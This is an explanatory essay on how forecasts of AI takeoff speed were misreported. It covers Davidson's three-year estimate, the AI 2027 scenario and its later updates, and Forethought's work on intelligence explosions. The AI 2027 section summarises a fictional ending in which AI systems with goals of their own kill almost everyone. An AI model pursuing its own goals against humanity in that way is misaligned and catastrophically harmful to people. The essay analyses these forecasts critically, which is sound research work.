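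He also did not derive the number from a model during the conversation. When he discussed what an economic model implied for the period between 20% and 100% automation, he spoke of effective compute growing about 30-fold a year, and conceivably 100-fold. A 1,000-fold yearly improvement means doubling about every five weeks. Faster growth after full automation would fit his model, in which algorithms are already doubling in efficiency about every ten weeks one year before that point. The promotional text may therefore be right that the number has some basis in the modeling, but it presents a conditional remark as a forecast.

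The same text says it will explain how "pretty good AI" could become "superhuman AI" within "just a few years". This sets a higher endpoint than Davidson's three-year estimate, which ends at full automation.

Some of the confusion started with Davidson himself. In the interview, after arguing that AI would automate AI research before the wider economy, he said that "you could easily imagine that really it's just one year" from the 20% level to full automation, and he called this "kind of the default". He later put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at only 20% to 25%.

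Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of Open Philanthropy's funding, featured 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* on its website, with the one-year remark as the only quotation and no median or range beside it. A visitor would reasonably conclude that Davidson expected takeoff to last a year. 80,000 Hours put the same quotation at the top of its own announcement but included his explanation of the three-year median further down.

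Podcast chapter headings leave even less room. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released an episode called *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), which has a chapter of almost 16 minutes titled "AI takeoff in 3 years". The heading omits the range and is also ambiguous. It could mean that takeoff will last three years or that it will begin three years after the episode, in September 2026. The previous chapter's title, "From 20% to 100% automation", is a good clue to the intended meaning, but people who see the heading alone, for example in a search result, don't have that clue.

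The most damaging small change of wording is to say that takeoff could take "as little as three years", which turns the median into a minimum. Readers would then think a shorter takeoff is impossible or very unlikely, although Davidson's estimate gives it a probability of 50%. "As much as three years" would be equally wrong, because it turns the median into a maximum. "About three years, but quite possibly less than one or more than ten" is longer but avoids both errors.

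### Readers who tested the assumptions

The most complete short summary of Davidson's result comes from a critic, the software engineer Steve Newman. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (Newman 2023) argued that AI improving itself might not lead to ever faster progress. In the discussion under that post, Newman summarized Davidson's result in one sentence that keeps the median of 2.9 years, the interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, and the phrases "could readily automate" and "cognitive tasks".

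Newman left out the condition about 2100. He also described the interval as Davidson's prediction, but it was the model's output, and Davidson's own interval was much wider.

Newman stated the estimate accurately, so he could say which parts he disputed. He thought AI would help research less than Davidson expected, because companies would need time to reorganize their work around it. He also thought the tasks left for people might require senior researchers, so junior staff whose work AI had taken over couldn't move to them. And progress might become harder near the human level, he thought, because text written by people would be less useful for training there. All three are reasons to expect a longer takeoff, but Newman didn't give his own estimate of its length.

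Newman made one mistake, writing that he didn't see training compute in the model. Another participant replied that it was the model's most important variable, and reminded him that the model mostly covers the time before AI matches people at everything, not the time from then to superintelligence.

Kannegieter (2023), in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gave five arguments for a slower path to full automation:

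- Training data could get worse as AI-written text fills the internet and copyright holders go to court.
- AI might need a breakthrough in abstract reasoning, which more computing power alone wouldn't provide.
- Automation might add less to economic growth than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for AI.
- Extra researchers might duplicate each other's work more than in the model.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could set chip production back by about 20 months.

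Despite the title, these arguments are mainly about the date when AI reaches full automation, which can change without making takeoff longer. If an invasion halted progress for 20 months before AI reached the 20% level, AI would reach both that level and full automation 20 months late, and the duration of takeoff would stay the same. If the halt came between the two levels, takeoff would last 20 months longer.

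To allow for duplicated work, the model raises research effort to a power below one. The default is 0.7, so doubling the effort produces 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62 times as much progress. In his argument about duplication, Kannegieter cited research that suggested a much lower power. At 0.1, doubling the effort produces only about 1.07 times as much progress, and the website's best-guess run reaches full automation in 2045 instead of 2040.

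He first summarized this as adding five years to the timeline. A commenter tried other settings and found that the same change added two years with aggressive inputs and three with the commenter's preferred ones. Kannegieter agreed that he should have written "adds five years under 'Best Guess' parameters". The correction restored the condition within the discussion, although anyone who had already copied the original summary would not have seen it. (He also called 2040 the "likeliest" date, but it is the result of a single run, and the median of the full simulation is 2043.)

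The commenter also had a more basic objection. If AI makes each researcher twice as fast, no additional people are working in parallel, so it isn't obvious that a penalty for duplicated work should apply. If it doesn't, Kannegieter's argument is weaker for the part of takeoff in which AI mainly assists people.

Another critic went through the model's code and found an assumption that is easy to miss on the website. Users enter the compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap down to the 20% level. The code then works out the requirement for every lower level from those two inputs. For AI that can automate 5% of tasks, the formula is

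requirement for 5% = requirement for 100% / gap^(9.5/7)

With Davidson's best guesses of 10³⁶ operations and a gap of 10⁴, AI at the 5% level needs about 10^30.6 operations. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson thought, but doesn't change their mind about the 20% level. They would enter 10³⁹ and 10⁷. The requirement for 20% stays at 10³², as intended, but the requirement for 5% falls to 10^29.5, even though they never decided that the easier tasks need less compute. In the critic's test, this brought the surge in AI investment forward by about two and a half years.

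The critic rewrote the formula to remove this effect. In one test with a very small gap, the new version changed the date of full automation by more than two years but lengthened takeoff by only about 0.1 years, from just over nine months with the original code. The critic gave Davidson's estimate as about 3.5 years, with 20% automation in 2036 and 100% in 2040. The 2040 date matches the website's best-guess run, so the 3.5 years probably come from that run rather than from the median of the simulation.

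### Outside the specialist media

Searches found no large news outlet that quoted the three-year estimate, although one may exist. The estimate seems to have spread mainly through podcasts, blogs and forums whose audiences already followed debates about advanced AI. Those audiences could often find the original report and sometimes question Davidson directly, as Kannegieter did. Even so, many retellings left out the range or changed the levels.

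The word "takeoff" also makes the estimate easier for later readers to misread. Ajeya Cotra wrote the earlier Open Philanthropy report that Davidson used to estimate the compute needed for full automation. Her *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) gives the "classic definition" of takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A reader who applies that definition to Davidson's three years will make the same mistake as Sarma and colleagues.

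Cotra considers both of those levels too vague and suggests measuring technological progress instead. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. This is a rate, so it isn't directly comparable with a takeoff of three years.

The table compares retellings of the duration on the six questions about Davidson's figure. It omits Kannegieter's review because that review's main results are dates, not durations.

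| Retelling | Statistic | Levels | Condition | Range | Whose view | Of what date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog review: about three years | Not given | 20% to 100% of human jobs | No deliberate slowdown, in a footnote | Not given in the text | Davidson's | January 2023 draft |
| 80,000 Hours interview: three years | Median, explained in words | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | No concerted slowdown | 20–25% chance of under one year, 20% of over ten | Davidson's | Draft, with one input he already thought too high |
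| Promotional text for the interview: "just a few years" | Not given | "Pretty good AI" to "superhuman AI" | Not given | Not given | Davidson's | Not given |
| Good Ventures' extract from 80,000 Hours: one year | "Kind of the default" | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Not given | Not given | Davidson's | Not given |
| Future of Life Institute chapter heading: three years | Not given | In the previous heading only | Not given | Not given | Davidson's, from the episode title | September 2023 |
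| Newman: 2.9 years | Median | AI that "could readily automate" 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Not given | 0.8 to 12.5 years | Davidson's, but the numbers are the model's | Not given |
| Critique of the code: about 3.5 years | Not given, probably a single run | 20% to 100% of cognitive work | Not given | Not given | Davidson's | Not given |

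## AI 2027 and the reports that its forecast had been delayed

Large newspapers seem to have ignored Davidson's three-year estimate, but several of them covered a forecast that partly grew out of his model. On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about how AI might develop over the next few years. *AI 2027* called the story a "best guess" and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy". Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, who had previously worked at OpenAI, later recalled that the team had used what was basically a simplified form of Davidson's takeoff model for a scrapped practice version of the story.

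In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of doom. He had moved his median date for AI as good as top human experts back by about two and a half years, but anyone who compared the two dates in those stories, 2027 and 2034, would have thought the delay was seven years. Before the end of 2026 he and his colleagues were again forecasting that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

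### One story and its dates

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents get better at programming. By early 2027 they can write nearly all of the company's code, and China steals OpenBrain's leading model. AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI, and by about the end of the year it far exceeds people at everything. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and in 2030 AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months to make its AI safer, and things turn out better.

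Eli Lifland told AXRP that the story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Co-author Scott Alexander gave more dates in the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, and they imply several takeoff durations:

| From | To | Time in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding, early 2027 | Superintelligence, early 2028 | About a year |
| Human level, mid-2027 | Superintelligence, early 2028 | Six to nine months |
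| Superintelligence, early 2028 | Most of the economy automated, about 2029 | One to two years |

None of these is comparable with Davidson's three years, which end roughly where the middle row begins.

A story needs one date for each event, so these durations come without ranges. But Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, answered "Sort of no", and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. Some of the authors, including Alexander, expected slower automation than in the story, though he didn't rule out that it would go faster. The authors also compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and called it impossible but still worth attempting.

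Separate supplements explain the team's forecasts of timelines and takeoff. Lifland said that the team mostly did not build the models behind them first and then write a story to illustrate the results. The takeoff forecast helped the team decide how far apart to place the milestones. Otherwise it mainly explained their reasoning, because making the takeoff twice as slow would have meant rewriting much of the story.

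Lifland also explained why "most likely" is a slippery description of any detailed story. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include a strange event. But over two years the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

so the story made up entirely of likely months is itself slightly unlikely. The authors therefore tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions, such as when AI takes off and whether its goals match ours, and accepted that many of the details would be wrong.

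### Why the title says 2027

The group uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean AI that can match the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2031. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a long time without changing the story's implications. 2027 was also still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely. Alexander mentioned this in the launch post and added that the story would be "annoying to change".

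Critics objected that people read a year in a title as a prediction. One argued in a forum discussion that the public was always going to focus on the date because it was so central to how Alexander introduced the story. Kokotajlo pointed to the first footnote on the front page, which describes the story as something like the authors' mode and their median as somewhat later. He said he had also explained the difference to a journalist before publication and hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

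The authors had to set the story in some year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But a reader who wanted the lead author's median could not find it in the footnote, which contains no dates and refers readers to the timelines supplement. As Kokotajlo remembered it, the supplement gave the medians of Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote it, but not his own.

Since the mode was earlier than the medians, the year in the title was more likely to be too early than too late, even if the forecasts were perfect. In June 2025 the authors said their updated models gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that a *superhuman coder*, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but slightly more demanding, would exist by the end of 2027. Their models therefore implied that even the first big step in the story would probably come after 2027.

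*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, makes a more modest claim in its introduction than in its title. The introduction says it is "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence will arrive by the end of the decade. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". The note came more than seven months after publication, but before the January news stories.

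### A graph that did not match the model

In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a very long critique of the timelines model. The critique examined a graph that the authors had shared on social media, which showed AI completing longer and longer tasks until a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. The critic showed that the curve didn't look like a typical run of the model with that arrival date, so a journalist could have copied the graph accurately and still misreported the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed with the criticism, apologized, promised to do better, and awarded the critic $500 for finding this and other mistakes.

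The critic's larger objection was to the model itself. It relies on the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of 15 minutes means that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The model started there in 2025, with the horizon doubling in the first 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that version even an infinite number of doublings takes only

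4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts.

This makes the date insensitive to inputs that ought to matter. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half of work, and Lifland thought it would need ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, the first is about 10 doublings away from 15 minutes and the second about 16. On the accelerating curve these take 29 and 37 months. The two forecasters disagreed about the requirement by a factor of 80, and it made a difference of eight months. With a constant doubling time it would have been more than two years. (These figures leave out the help that AI gives to research, which the model adds separately.)

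In a more extreme test, a Reddit user lowered the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which would describe an AI that could do essentially nothing. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026, so someone who looked only at the mode would have seen nothing wrong with the forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of the corrections but not the main conclusion. They argued that nobody has good data on some of the most important factors, so modelers have to estimate them by judgment or leave them out, and they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland conceded that the supplement didn't prominently explain how much it depended on judgment. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because he worried that some readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that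 this reason might be a rationalization.

According to the team, the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the story, and almost none of the people who reviewed late drafts of the story looked at the timelines supplement. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

### What the newspapers reported in January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the group replaced this model with the *AI Futures Model*, which covers both timelines and takeoff. Within days, newspapers reported that the forecast had been delayed. The AI Futures Project complained that most of them had compared the mode of the old forecast with a run of the new model using median parameters, and had mistaken Lifland's results for Kokotajlo's view. It also complained that some had implied the authors were once confident in 2027.

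The Guardian's story is available in full in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The complaint about confidence looks weak here, because the reporter wrote that the team had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some of them had longer timelines. The other two complaints are fair. The reporter then contrasted 2027 with "the early 2030s" for autonomous coding and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The story attributes the early 2030s to "Kokotajlo and his co-authors", but Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder at the time was late 2029, while Lifland's was 2032.

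The same article quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since lengthened slightly. A careful reader could have inferred that 2027 was the wrong starting point for measuring the delay.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also correctly describes 2027 as "the most likely year", and the AI Futures Project didn't accuse it of implying confidence. The reporter did compare that year with the new model's results. The complaint that the article mixed up the two forecasters is only partly fair, since it attributes the 2034 date to the group's "new modelling" and separately quotes Kokotajlo saying "around 2030".

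However, it presents that quotation as his explanation of the December update, although he wrote the post in November. The article also reports "about a three-year delay" alongside a move from 2027 to 2034 for superintelligence, without explaining how both can be true. The three-year figure is close to the actual change in the authors' medians.

The quotation in the headline comes from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who took no part in the forecast and told the paper that he disagreed with the forecast's timeline. He said that AI could be the last technology humanity builds if nobody works out how to make it safe. The headline leaves out that condition and places the warning "in 'doom timeline'", as though one of the forecasters had made it.

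The business magazine *Inc.* published the least accurate version. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In *AI 2027*, humanity dies in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. *AI 2027* was published in April, which may explain the mistake.

Sheridan's article shares several quotations with the Guardian's and seems to be largely a rewrite of it, but it omits the words "most likely" and the mention of longer timelines. The AI Futures Project accused Inc only of implying confidence, but Sheridan also compared 2027 with 2034 and gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's own forecast.

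The AI Futures Project made all three complaints about the Daily Mirror, which promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left" until the end of humanity. The new model doesn't forecast when, or whether, that will happen. The project made the two complaints about mismatched numbers against the Washington Post too, and also complained that the Post had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. That is a smaller error than the comparison with 2034, because his old mode and old median were only a year apart.

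| Outlet | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared the old mode with a different statistic | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Complaint mostly unfair | Yes | Yes |
| Independent | No complaint | Yes | Partly |
| Inc | Yes | Yes, though no complaint | Yes, though no complaint |
| Washington Post | No complaint | Complaint | Complaint |
| Daily Mirror | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint |

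The authors took some of the blame for the comparison of unlike statistics, which they called "wrong, but tricky", because they hadn't shown their new mode or their old medians "very prominently". The website had labeled its default results as Lifland's, though. They also said that journalists weren't the only people who had trouble following how the authors' views had changed.

Others introduced more errors as they repeated the story. The Guardian had written that in one ending AI kills everyone "by mid-2030". TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, gave the date as "by the mid-2030s", about five years later. The Marketing AI Institute reported a "new consensus" among the authors that AGI would arrive around 2030. That was Kokotajlo's view, but Lifland's median was several years later.

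Rodriguez, a sympathetic interviewer who had spoken to Davidson in 2023, later interviewed Kokotajlo. The episode summary contains the most common mistake, giving 2027 as Kokotajlo's median when he published AI 2027. His median had changed two months earlier.

### The same statistic at both ends

The fair comparison uses one statistic, one milestone and one forecaster at a time. The AI Futures Project published these AGI medians after the news stories appeared:

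| Forecaster | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

(The totals follow the group's convention that a year on its own means the middle of that year.)

A newspaper that reported a delay of two to four years would have been right, but most of that delay happened before the December release that prompted the stories. Between November and January, Kokotajlo's median moved by about five months, and Lifland's moved slightly earlier. Lifland had already seen intermediate results from the new model by November, so it did influence his forecast, but earlier than the newspapers reported.

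The delay also looks smaller alongside Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. In 2018 his median was around 2070, by a rough reconstruction from his other forecasts, and in early 2020 it was around 2050. In November 2020 he gave even odds that humanity would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, which isn't quite the same milestone. By the end of 2022 his AGI median was 2027. The delay during 2025 moved his forecast back to roughly where it had been five years earlier.

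Lifland's forecast had also changed in a way that none of the Guardian, Independent or Inc articles mentioned. In April 2025 his median dates for the superhuman coder and AGI were 2030 and 2031. In January 2026 his medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were two and a half to three years apart. Some of the difference comes from the new starting milestone, which is a little easier to reach, and the gap between two median dates isn't the same as a median duration. Still, Lifland seems to have come to expect a substantially slower takeoff as well as a later one. Kokotajlo's gap was only about a year. The reported time for society to react between automated coding and AGI therefore depended heavily on which man a journalist quoted, and the papers had confused the two.

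### The forecasts shorten again

Less than three months after the January stories, both men reversed part of the delay. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, dated 2 April, moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their AGI medians also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The update was about timelines, not takeoff, and the time between the two milestones barely changed because both moved by similar amounts.

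METR had revised its time horizon measurements, and new models were continuing the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone is worth

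log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6 months

or about a third of the shift in his median.

This reversal seems to have attracted much less attention than the delay. One small site that covered it was more accurate than the national newspapers had been in January. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) names the milestone and gives each forecaster's old and new medians. The writer may have been more careful, but accurate reporting was also easier this time because the authors had put the matching figures next to each other.

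In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. The group was no longer satisfied with time horizons alone, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. One new method uses AI companies' revenue. The other, the group's favorite, uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes the companies' programmers.

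A simple version of the uplift method fits on one line. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂ 19 × 5 ≈ 21 months

which leads from August 2026 to about May 2028. His estimates from time horizons and revenue gave similar dates. He took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, though he had chosen the inputs to all three by judgment.

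Timelines became slightly shorter in August, but the model's takeoff became somewhat slower. The revised model included the delay between finding a better algorithm and training a new AI with it, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. A reader who knew only that the forecasts had "shortened" would have wrongly concluded that takeoff had become faster.

Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, adjusted the model's takeoff at both ends. In each simulated run, he limited the time from Automated Coder to AGI to two, five or ten years, or set no limit, with equal probability. He did this because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Half of these options rule out a takeoff of more than five years, so the limits roughly halve the probability of one. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would prevent any takeoff shorter than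 six months. These adjustments make Halstead's range narrower than the model's, whereas Davidson had made his range wider than his own model's.

The August forecasts are also the first set in which every forecast assumes that AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, which complicates any comparison with January. Ruling out slowdowns can only make a forecast earlier, so for any author who had previously allowed for them, part of the apparent change comes from the new assumption rather than from new evidence about AI.

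### The update of November 2026

The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of their 2025 scenario.

They now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than any of his colleagues, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His median moved at least a year earlier in three months, faster than it had moved later during 2025. The new forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They warned that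 they had published in a hurry and might have made errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions.

Some of the November coverage was much more careful than the January stories. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026), a long article on a Chinese news portal, includes the condition about slowdowns, Kokotajlo's earlier 50% and the uncertainty in METR's estimates. But the one-line summary attached to it describes the forecast date as having moved forward by five months. The article itself correctly gives five months as the lead over the 2025 story. The forecast had moved by at least a year, so someone who saw only the summary would have thought the change was less than half its real size.

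Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in the American defense publication Defense One that according to experts, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 was that AI would *probably* take over AI research. Superintelligence is a later milestone, so "may" is sensible, but anyone who used the Defense One headline to summarize the group's forecast would get both the milestone and the probability wrong.

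The authors' own title also overstated their forecast. The full title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but they had forecast only that this was "likely", with a condition about slowdowns that the title omits. "After all" also suggests that 2027 had been their prediction from the start, though in January they had complained about journalists who implied that they were ever confident in 2027.

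In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also warned against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot and companies or governments might still decide to slow down.

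## Estimates of how fast AI would improve once it automates AI research

The November 2026 forecast is about when AI will take over AI research, not how fast AI would improve after that. Tom Davidson, who made the three-year estimate, had tried to estimate that speed with Tom Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an August 2025 paper for the research organization Forethought. They asked how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year once AI had fully automated AI research, if the amount of computing power stayed fixed from then on.

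Davidson and Houlden guessed that there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. Both numbers assume that AI has already automated AI research. They called their analysis speculative and warned that guesswork had strongly influenced the results.

A *software intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating pace, without more or better chips. "Software" here means algorithms, training data, the tools that let a model run code, and everything else in AI development except computing power.

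### Three uncertain inputs

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 9.8 orders of magnitude |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. But the AI researchers have no more chips for their experiments than the people did, so the middle estimate is that software improves only eight times as fast. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power, which stops in this scenario, so overall AI progress is only four times as fast as before.

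The second input, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of software takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. At an *r* of 1.2 each doubling is about 11% shorter than the last, and at 0.7 it is about 35% longer.

Most of the evidence on *r* comes from an earlier paper, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). It started with image recognition, where Epoch AI had compared efficiency gains with the growing number of researchers and estimated a median *r* of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other areas ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. These figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training, so Eth and Davidson raised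 their best guess to between 1 and 4.

They then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in the past had more computing power for experiments every year, and some of the progress credited to their work may have come from that increase. This last adjustment matters most because it moves the bottom of the range from the threshold of an explosion to well below it. The paper's summary reports that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing and mentions the shortage of chips as an obstacle, but it doesn't give the lowered range.

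The third input is how much better software could become before it reaches fundamental limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls as software approaches those limits. Their range for this input is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which would take 6 to 16 years at the recent pace of progress, about a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. Davidson based the range largely on interviews about how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain. He later agreed that it would be fair to use a much wider range and give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

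In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), an episode of Forethought's podcast, a colleague, James Tillman, doubted an estimate of how far AI could improve that was based on a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Applied to brains, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. If the limits to improvement are closer than the estimate suggests, an intelligence explosion would end sooner.

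A rough calculation shows how the inputs interact. Suppose that software used to double about every seven months and now doubles in less than one. Over the first year:

- With *r* fixed at 0.7, AI makes less than two years of progress.
- With *r* fixed at 1, it makes four years of progress.
- With *r* fixed at 1.2 and no limits, progress becomes infinite after about eight months.
- With *r* falling steadily from 1.2 to zero over 9.8 orders of magnitude, it makes about four years of progress.

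The last case uses all three middle values. Its result is almost the same as with no acceleration, because the limits cancel nearly all of the extra progress from the feedback loop. This is a simplified version of the model, but it helps explain why Davidson and Houlden think three years of progress in one year is likely and ten is not.

It also shows that the 60% is not the probability of an explosion, because AI could make more than three years of progress in a year without accelerating if the initial speed-up is large enough. In Eth and Davidson's example, software doubles in three days at first and *r* is 0.9. AI makes about five years of progress in the first year, one and a half in the second and one in the third.

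Eth and Davidson put the probability of an explosion at 30% to 60% if AI automates the research and nobody prevents it. They give this estimate in a footnote, where they explain that they were reluctant to state it because readers might "anchor too strongly on the exact probability". In the main text they call an explosion "at least decently likely", which one reader could take to mean 30% and another 80%. I prefer the number, because a range that wide already shows how uncertain the estimate is.

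Davidson and Houlden acknowledge other limits of the model. They assume that progress follows smooth trends, so they probably underestimate the chances of both very large and very small effects. They don't represent how AI would find improvements. They also hold computing power fixed, which is cautious because companies would probably keep adding chips, and that would add to progress.

Training time could also delay an explosion. Eth and Davidson consider a first training run of two months, with each later run 10% shorter than the one before. The total training time then stays under 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months, however many runs there are. If each run is 25% shorter, the limit is eight months. But shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains, so the software improves more slowly.

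### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2030. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, if AI research is automated, there is a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. The chances of automation by the end of 2030 followed by progress this fast are then 30% (0.50 × 0.60) and 10% (0.50 × 0.20), so a writer who reports the estimates without the condition doubles both. For the three-year result to be more likely than not overall, the chance of automation would have to exceed about 83% (0.50 / 0.60).

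Multiplying the two probabilities gives only an approximate answer, because they are related. Eth and Davidson argue that if automation comes early, software will probably be further from its limits, which makes an explosion more likely. If so, the 60% should be somewhat higher for automation by 2030 and lower for automation decades later. The year of rapid progress also starts when automation does, so it could run into 2031.

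### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse argued more broadly that once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers, the world will probably see a century of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate this pace, they imagined the past century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours and President Kennedy having 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

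Their argument doesn't require a software intelligence explosion. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because running AI of a given ability was becoming about ten times more efficient each year and the computing power available to run it was growing 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much research effort as humans do, its growth rate mostly determines how fast the total grows, even if AI's growth has slowed a lot by then.

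They then calculated how much research effort a century in a decade would take:

10^(1/0.75) × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

The first factor is the increase needed to make progress ten times faster immediately, given that extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The second is ten years of 40% growth, ten times the usual 4%, to maintain that pace as new ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse raised the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten million-fold in the decade. (Elsewhere they give ten billion-fold for what seems to be the same scenario, but both figures are far above the requirement.)

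Most of that margin disappears under an assumption they discuss in a footnote. If researchers have to wait for experiments that can only be done one after another, more effort might help much less. In one such model, ten million times as much effort makes progress only about 13 times faster. That is still more than ten times faster, but after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

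They attached two conditions to the main claim: the world keeps scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down, and the decade starts soon after AI matches human researchers. They specified that they did not mean the ten years from 2025. Their forecast of when AI will match human researchers differs between versions of the paper. They call this fairly likely "within the coming decade or two" in one version and "within the coming years" in another.

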